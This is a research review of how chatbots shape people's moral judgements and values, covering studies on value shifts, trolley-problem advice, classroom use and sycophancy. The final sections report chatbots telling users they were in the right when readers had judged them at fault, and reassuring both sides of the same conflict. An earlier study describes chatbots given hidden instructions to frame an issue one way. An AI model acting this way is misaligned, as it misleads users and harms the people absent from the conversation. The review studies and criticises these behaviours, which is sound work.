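Even a chatbot that recommends nothing selects, orders and words the considerations it raises. If the nurse asks whom to consult, the order of the names may affect whom she calls first. One reply to her could begin with her colleague's reduced hours and second job, describe the colleague as exhausted, and mention the residents at the end. Another could begin with the resident who has seizures and call the colleague negligent. Both replies could be accurate without giving advice, but they would probably incline the nurse toward different decisions.

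Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend less or more on defence, had them discuss it with one of three chatbots, and asked again. All three gave the same accurate information about the budget. One was neutral, and the other two had hidden instructions to frame the issue around values that favoured either lower or higher spending. Compared with the neutral group, users of the other two moved in the direction their chatbot favoured, though some moved the other way, including about a third of the conservatives whose chatbot favoured cuts and over half of the liberals whose chatbot favoured increases.

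The chatbot that favoured cuts emphasised what the money could do for education and healthcare, so it raised different considerations as well as using different words. But it did so because the researchers told it to. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot about a personal dilemma, nobody has told it which side to favour.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes much closer to that position. In each of the study's three phases, participants wrote advice for someone facing a different real dilemma from an online forum. Each dilemma set the person's own ambitions against what they owed to others. One person had been offered a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, aged 23, had signed a tenancy agreement two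 hours away from a younger sibling he cared for.

After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about values, rating from 1 to 6 how similar they were to described people with various aims. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the questionnaire, divides values into a personal half (independence, pleasure, achievement and power) and a social half (security, tradition and concern for others). Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating for social values from their average for personal ones. All the groups started at about −0.4, the score of someone who averages 4.2 for personal values and 4.6 for social ones.

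Nobody used AI in the first or third phase. In the second, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for the main things to consider. The other 50 participants read the fixed text. Afterwards, all three chatbot groups had moved towards personal values compared with the readers.

| Chatbot | Shift towards personal values, compared with readers (points) | Effect size (*d*) |
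|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These effects are small to medium, about as large as those of exercises designed to change people's values. Nearly all of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their ratings shifted, so users can't judge whether a chatbot is influencing them by how much they like or trust it.

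Participants' advice also shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. But the advice did not become detectably more alike across participants, because each person borrowed from a different conversation and the dilemma explained far more of the variation in the advice than the chatbot did. A study that only checked whether chatbots make people's advice more uniform would therefore have missed the shift in values.

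The cause of the shift is much less clear. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it reflects the models' leanings, since earlier research found that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western countries. But they did not measure whether the chatbots' messages gave more space to personal considerations than to social ones. The chatbot and fixed-text conditions also differed in several ways. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while a chatbot could add new ones. People who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task and had to put their own thoughts into words, so talking the problem over with a friend might have had the same effect.

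We also don't know whether anyone's verdict changed, because the researchers did not score which option the advice favoured. A shift of 0.4 points would matter most to people already close to undecided. The shift might also be an improvement. If the 23-year-old has been putting everyone else first for years, advice that gives his own life a little more weight may be better.

By the end of the third phase, the difference between the chatbot groups and the readers had almost disappeared (between −0.06 and 0.08 points). Roughly a third of this change came from the readers, whose scores rose by 0.11, while those of the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The third phase used a new dilemma and nobody went back to the one they had discussed, so the study did not test whether a user can undo the influence by waiting a night before deciding. Even a brief shift can have lasting consequences if the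 user accepts the job before the shift fades.

### Chatbots that take a side

People's verdicts can change much more when a chatbot recommends one. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. The analysis covers only the 767 who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so it describes the effect on fairly attentive readers.

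In one version of the dilemma, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. When ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, 63 percent of participants approved of pushing him, compared with 25 percent when it had argued against. Across both versions, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made differed by advice in much the same way as the real ones, which should not have happened if they had been right.

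The same researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 1,269 people read advice about the bridge case. The researchers deleted the argument for some participants, leaving only the recommendation, and also told some that the advice came from a "moral advisor", without mentioning ChatGPT.

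| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with its reasons than with the reasons deleted (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were not significantly more likely to follow it. The researchers suspect that people accept any advice to escape an unpleasant choice, then persuade themselves that the advice was sound.

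This explanation fits the data, but even the advice "without reasons" implied one. People saw ChatGPT answer a question about sacrificing one person to save five, which already contains the main argument for pushing. The experiment also had no condition in which people read reasons without a recommendation, the condition most relevant to a thinking partner. It therefore shows that reasons add little to the effect of a recommendation, but leaves open whether they have an effect on their own.

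A chatbot can also argue against a judgement the user has already made. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge two trolley cases. They then showed each person a counterargument that ChatGPT had written from five perspectives. Afterwards, 32 percent reversed their judgement about diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37 percent reversed their judgement about pushing a man in front of it.

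| Reversed their judgement | Ages 19 to 28 | Ages 65 to 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Bridge | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals was not quite significant (*p* = .08). Only 12 percent of the older adults had used an LLM before, compared with 84 percent of the younger ones, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the difference. Trust in AI did not predict who would reverse, but finding the judgement difficult did.

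Every participant in the study received a counterargument, so some of the reversals may have had little to do with its content. People sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the objection aloud, which could easily have suggested that the answer was wrong. A human's counterargument might also have worked as well as ChatGPT's.

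### How long the influence lasts

Some of these effects last much longer than the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* used two chatbots, one built to argue from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and gave a verdict on every dilemma. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than bad. The other ten involved similar harms with smaller benefits, so both rules and consequences counted against causing the harm.

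The two sets of verdicts make it possible to calculate separate scores for consequences and rules:

- Consequence score = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected
- Rule score = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − consequence score)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and five of the ten high-benefit ones has a consequence score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Both the benefits and the rule against harm clearly matter to this person.

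Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own arguments. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in their rule scores and 0.98 in their consequence scores. Two weeks later, when participants judged the same 20 dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but some participants may simply have remembered their earlier verdicts.

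A second experiment, with 274 people, provides some evidence that the influence carries over to new questions. It included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, which the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less supportive of nearly every policy. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no comparable indirect effect. These results depend on a statistical link between the scores and the policy ratings, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups. People also rated the policies straight after the conversations, so the results don't show that the influence lasts.

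Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that discussing only four scenarios with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgments, and that the changes were still present two weeks later. The 53 participants rated how immoral acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings didn't change for scenarios where a second chatbot discussed something other than morality, though participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

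Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and this chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out. But ratings in the scenarios without persuasion started near the middle on average, so they are a poor check for drift. A better check would use equally extreme ratings that nobody had tried to change.

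These studies don't show that a chatbot's influence is temporary as long as it withholds its verdict, because participants in the two-week studies judged the same cases again, while those in the thinking-partner study moved on to a new dilemma. The direction of the influence may also change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Someone who returns to a chatbot after an update may get a different emphasis without knowing it.

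### Being moved by reasons

A defender of chatbots can accept all these findings and reply that people deliberate so that reasons can change their minds. Suppose the nurse intends to report her colleague immediately. If the chatbot asks who would cover the night shifts and she decides to arrange cover first, her plan has changed because her reasoning has improved.

This is right, so a change of verdict is not in itself evidence of harm. But the reply covers only people who changed their minds because of the reasons. It does not fit well with the participants who followed a bare recommendation as readily as a reasoned one. The counterargument study is harder to classify. People who found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, which is how a sensible person might respond to a good objection. In the bridge case, however, the older adults who reversed their judgement also scored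 lower on nearly every test of cognitive ability. Some of them may have found the argument hard to answer rather than convincing.

Good reasons can also mislead if they all support the same side. A jury that heard only the defence barrister would be poorly placed to decide, even if everything the barrister said was true and every reason for acquittal was sound. A chatbot's user also often hears only one speaker. A better test than whether the reasons were good may be whether the user's new view would survive hearing the considerations that the chatbot left out. Researchers could present those considerations to half of the participants after the conversation. If many of them moved back towards their original views, the chatbot's selection of considerations had caused much of the initial change.

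Human advisers also choose which considerations to mention. A friend who regrets staying in one city will probably emphasize the advantages of a job elsewhere. But that friend advises only a few people, and another friend may have the opposite regret. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's values in the same direction, so a user who consults a second chatbot to correct for the first may instead reinforce the first one's influence.

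### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge a chatbot's influence without first agreeing on which views are correct. It compares that influence with the effect of deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens about public policies before and after a period of deliberation. Between the surveys, the citizens receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people in these polls change their minds mainly because they recognise good reasons. If chatbots shift opinion in a similar way, that counts in their favour, though it doesn't settle the matter.

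Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation with one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the relevant conversations (*p* = .02 for the political proposals and .01 for those about chatbots). The travel group showed no such association, but it was only a third as large, so an association would have been harder to detect. This weakens the evidence that the two groups differed.

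The chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which was one of the polls' most valuable effects. The average gap shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, although they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that chatbot users, unlike poll participants, don't have to listen to anyone who holds the opposing view.

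### Whether the standard suits moral dilemmas

This standard would be hard to apply to personal dilemmas, partly because data is lacking. No poll has covered the nurse's case. Organisers could ask citizens whether employees should report colleagues who sleep at work, but that question leaves out the resident with seizures and the reduced hours, the facts that should affect her decision most.

The standard also relies mainly on averages. Suppose that deliberation raises average support for reporting a colleague from 5 to 6 out of 10. A chatbot could match this result by raising every user's support by one point, or by raising support by four points among half of its users and lowering it by two among the rest, which would drive them much further apart. Hewitt and colleagues examine the spread of opinion separately, but both chatbots would score the same on their main comparison.

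The average matters for a public policy because everyone has to live with the same decision. But in a personal dilemma, two people with the same job offer could reasonably choose differently if one's partner could move later and the other's couldn't. A chatbot that helped both of them might not shift the average choice at all.

Citizens are entitled to decide their country's tax policy together, so a fair procedure gives the result some legitimacy even for those who disagree with it, but they have no similar right to decide whether a woman should read the letters she promised her father she would burn. If a random sample deliberated carefully and favoured reading them, she would learn what other people think, but she would still have made the promise. A random sample also leaves out most people with a stake in a particular case. The nurse has more reason to listen to her colleague and the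 residents' families than to several hundred strangers.

Hewitt and colleagues don't present their standard as final. They acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, so the polls involve selection too. A chatbot could match the polls through a quite different process, or differ from them because it gave people better information. For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls.

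Their idea of comparing a chatbot's influence with that of human discussion is still useful for moral dilemmas, provided that both groups discuss the same case. The thinking-partner experiment could add a group that discusses the job offer with two or three people who disagree about it, for as long as the other participants talk to a chatbot. If both groups shifted towards personal values, the most likely cause would be talking the problem through. If only the chatbot users shifted, the models' choice of considerations would be a much more likely cause.

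## Reports from classrooms and everyday use

Students on a master's course in Sweden discussed one dilemma first with each other and then with a chatbot. Grande, Kiesler and Francisco R (2024), in *Student Perspectives on Using a Large Language Model (LLM) for an Assignment*, describe the course, which taught computing students to analyse dilemmas in four steps:

1. awareness: noticing that there is an ethical dilemma
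2. responsibility: working out whose problem it is
3. critical thinking: examining the options with several ethical theories
4. action: choosing one option

In the case they discussed, a young researcher called Andreas has had a paper accepted at a conference in Hawaii. Nobody can attend online, so everyone has to fly there. If Andreas stays at home, the conference won't publish his paper. He will soon need a job to support his family.

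For the third step, students filled in a grid with a row for each option and a column for each party: Andreas, his family, other academics and the planet. Each cell listed benefits and harms, with the probability of each marked high, medium or low. Flying got a plus for Andreas, because he might never have another chance to see Hawaii, and a minus for the planet. The grid recorded how likely each effect was but not how much it mattered, so the students still had to weigh the effects.

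Every group chose ChatGPT, and Grande and colleagues analysed the reports of 12 of the 16 groups. One group wrote that LLMs "provide a structured framework to assess complex ethical dilemmas". Other groups found options they had missed, such as having a colleague present the paper. ChatGPT also suggested attending online, which the case ruled out. It didn't choose an option for the students, and they approved of that.

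Two groups of students called ChatGPT's answers generic. One complained of "textbook definitions" that didn't address Andreas's situation, and the other of "ethics in a void". But the first group also credited ChatGPT with suggesting that Andreas ask his colleagues for advice, which the students hadn't thought of even though it would apply to almost any dilemma at work.

Grande, who taught the course, thought that the students' understanding of the theories improved between the class discussions and the written reports. But the reports came later and included material from ChatGPT, so they would probably have looked better even if the students' understanding had not improved. Less experienced students trusted ChatGPT too much, and one group accepted partly false answers about why conferences take place in remote locations. Grande and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot helps with awareness,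 the first of the four steps.

### Interviews with three AI characters

*From Dialogue to Deliberation* (Smith, Castles and Rosenberg, 2026) describes a class in engineering economy, which teaches engineers to compare the costs and benefits of projects. Each student first recommended a course of action on one of two campus projects, a local power system or paving that absorbs stormwater. Pairs of students then interviewed three characters played by AI for about ten minutes each: a licensed engineer, a manager responsible for the institution's money, and a community advocate. Each pair wrote a joint recommendation, and each student wrote a reflection.

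Two reviewers looked for signs of good deliberation in 21 student reflections. These signs were very close to what the students had been told to write about.

| What the reflection asked | What the reviewers looked for | Students |
|---|---|---|
| How your perspective changed | Changed or expanded thinking | 15 of 21 |
| Which economic and ethical concepts guided you | Ethical and economic reasons together | 14 of 21 |
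| What you learned about balancing cost with sustainability and resilience | An explicit trade-off | 13 of 21 |

A student who has to explain how her perspective changed will usually find some change to report, particularly when her teacher will read the answer, so it is more surprising that six students reported none. The reported changes could also be small, because Smith and colleagues counted finding better reasons for the same choice as a change. As an example, they quote a student who wrote that their opinion "did not really change" but that the interviews had made them consider more of the reasons behind it. That could be a real improvement in reasoning or a polite way of answering the question.

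Before the interviews, only five of the 21 students had mentioned ethics or public welfare. Later, 14 combined ethical and economic reasons, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because they use different categories and come from different assignments.

In Seo and colleagues' discussions with AI characters, one pair had technical trouble and could hardly use the characters, but a reflection from that pair still combined ethics with economics and recognised trade-offs. The study had no comparison group, unlike the values exercise with 70 business ethics students, and this pair is the nearest thing to one. A single pair proves very little, but the result suggests that the case and the questions may have prompted much of the reasoning. A second class could read a page of objections from each character instead of interviewing them, which would show what the conversation adds.

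### Stories written with and without AI

In *Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care* (Kiani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 19 students each wrote three short stories about future technology for a course in information technology ethics. The teacher banned AI for the first story, allowed it without guidance for the second, and taught students how to use it for the third. The researchers checked each story for 12 ethical principles, six from an ethics of justice, such as universal rules, and six from an ethics of care, such as attention to vulnerability.

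With unrestricted AI, many students submitted nearly identical plots, often about robots that become conscious and deserve rights. Some admitted that ChatGPT had written most of the story. These stories had a smaller variety of justice principles than those written without AI. Stories written with guidance had about the same variety of justice principles as those written without AI, and a greater variety of care principles (*d* = 0.86).

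Kiani and colleagues conclude that guidance can help students consider more ethical perspectives, but they accept that the study can't establish the cause. The topic changed each time, from facial recognition to humanoid robots to AI's effect on jobs, and a story about a humanoid robot raises questions about relationships and feelings. The class exercises and the time available changed too. The paper is also inconsistent about the balance between the two outlooks. Its discussion reports less emphasis on justice when students could use AI freely, but its totals show justice rising from 55 to 59 percent of the principles found.

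As in Choi's study, the ideas in the finished work may have come from the chatbot. Some students clearly did think about what ChatGPT gave them. One turned a plot about a man paid to sit in a room all day into a story about pointless work that hides the loss of real jobs. Counting principles would not distinguish that story from one a student had pasted in unread. Students spent less time on the stories once they could use AI and were just as satisfied with them, which is consistent with either thinking about the output or pasting it in unread.

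### Students who graded a chatbot

In Cedrone's *Generative AI Use in a Business Ethics Course Assignment*, 112 students over two semesters answered a question themselves, put the same question to a chatbot, and graded its answer. They had to use a chatbot but could choose which one, and 88 named ChatGPT. Most found the chatbot's answer general, vague and short of detail. More than half thought it would earn at least a C, but few would have trusted it to earn an A or a B.

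The assignment almost guaranteed this result, so it supports the complaint about generic analyses less strongly than it seems to. The students had asked how technology infringes on privacy and whether it harms any business practices, a question with no people in it and no facts to be specific about. They also knew which answer was their own, and they posted their verdicts where their teacher and classmates could read them. In Aharoni and colleagues' blind test, by contrast, judges usually preferred GPT-4's answer to a student's.

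When one student asked the chatbot to refer to the course textbook, it made up facts about the chapter. Other students pointed out that a vague answer is less likely to contain a mistake. A reader may therefore find nothing wrong with a chatbot's analysis only because it contains few specific claims.

### Who asks for moral guidance

Outside the classroom, nobody tells people to list the affected parties or compare ethical theories, and many just ask what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports an automated analysis of a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

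Health accounted for 27 percent of these requests, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and money for 11. Ethics had its own category but was not among the four largest. Moral dilemmas could still be common, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A nurse's question about whether to report a colleague would probably be filed under careers. About 22 percent of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, and others may have had one without saying so.

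Young people seem especially likely to ask AI for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. In another survey, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Martin Bekker, a lecturer in Johannesburg, says in Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026) that many of his students take such advice from a chatbot instead of a friend or counsellor. This is one teacher's impression, but replacing a friend would matter most, since a friend may know the other person involved.

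In two surveys of 695 Americans in total, Zheng, Law and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were modest, at .31 and .33, which means religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask.

The most likely explanation is that religious people ask everyone for advice more often. How often people consulted 13 nonreligious, non-AI sources, including other people, statistically accounted for 81 percent of the link in the first survey and 66 percent in the second. If this explanation is right, a chatbot may often be one adviser among several, which would limit the harm from anything it leaves out. But each survey took place at a single time, so it can't show cause and effect, and people who tend to give high ratings on every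 question would produce some of the same pattern. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority explained a smaller part of the link. The surveys didn't ask whether people wanted a verdict or help with their own reasoning.

Religious users may also find that the answer omits their tradition. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covers research from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI on how chatbots handle religion. According to The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), many users expect religious perspectives, but the research did not test whether including them improves the advice or the decision.

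### One side of the story

A chatbot usually knows about a personal conflict only from the user. Suppose the nurse tells a chatbot that her colleague sleeps on duty and puts residents at risk. That evening, the colleague tells the same chatbot that the home has cut her hours, that she is exhausted from a second job, and that another nurse is trying to get her dismissed. A sycophantic chatbot would reassure both women. Each is the stakeholder the other is most likely to overlook or describe unfairly, and neither can correct the other's account because she isn't part of that conversation.

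Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. One common form was agreeing outright with the user that the other person was in the wrong. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against an answer and 9 percent when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships. Another Claude model judged which conversations contained sycophancy, so the exact figures are uncertain.

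Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models cleared the writer in 51 percent of cases. The models had to give a one-word verdict, which most people seeking advice don't ask for. Ordinary requests may produce even more reassurance, because the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study blamed the writer far less often in free-form replies.

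### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues published three experiments together in *Science* in March 2026, including the one in which 800 people discussed a real conflict. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum in which readers had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either defended or criticised their actions. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

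| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of a sycophantic reply on feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Effect on willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects are in points on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but this did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgement of the conflict. A neutral tone did not significantly reduce that influence either.

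The comparison group makes these effects harder to interpret. In the live chats, the second chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference is therefore between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. Some of it may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. A group that talked to a balanced chatbot, or to none, would have shown how much the flattery contributed.

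It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous ones, and nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have had good reason to think they were right. The imagined conflicts are firmer evidence of harm because outsiders had already judged the behaviour wrong.

The researchers left out a neutral chatbot partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Someone who uses a chatbot as a thinking partner, describes a quarrel and receives a balanced list of considerations may therefore take the list as approval of their conduct. Participants also often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, replies had more influence on people who thought the source was objective. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a validated measure of sycophancy for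 cases where no answer is provably correct, but if users supply the ratings, they may also mistake sycophancy for objectivity.

### Hearing from the other party

A newer test resembles the case of the two nurses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines where in training sycophancy emerges, uses 1,591 pairs of posts, each made up of an original post and a retelling of the same conflict from the other person's side. A model that clears both writers counts as sycophantic. This test depends less on the forum's readers being right, because it mainly checks whether the model contradicts itself. It would be unfair only in conflicts where nobody did anything wrong.

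Results from such tests may not match what users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models in their consumer apps with the same models used through the programming interface. Companies often tune the apps to be warm and supportive, qualities that overlap with the tests' definition of sycophancy.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on artificial conversations about relationships in which the user criticises the first answer or adds a lot of one-sided detail. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from these conversations.

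*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) brings the perspectives of other affected people into a model's training. Users can try something similar with a prompt. Cooper and Velásquez's five sections stopped one model from accepting the writer's framing, though only in ten posts. A user could also retell the conflict as the other person would and ask again in a new conversation. If the chatbot reassures both sides, its reassurance is worth very little. The retelling may help even before the chatbot replies, because the user has to work out what the other person would say, though they might get it wrong.

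A chatbot can disagree with users too much, so the training study also measures how often its models become too critical. Some of the posts it uses describe abuse. A person whose partner has hurt them may be right not to want to apologise or repair the relationship, and a chatbot that always argues for the absent partner would make it harder for them to leave.
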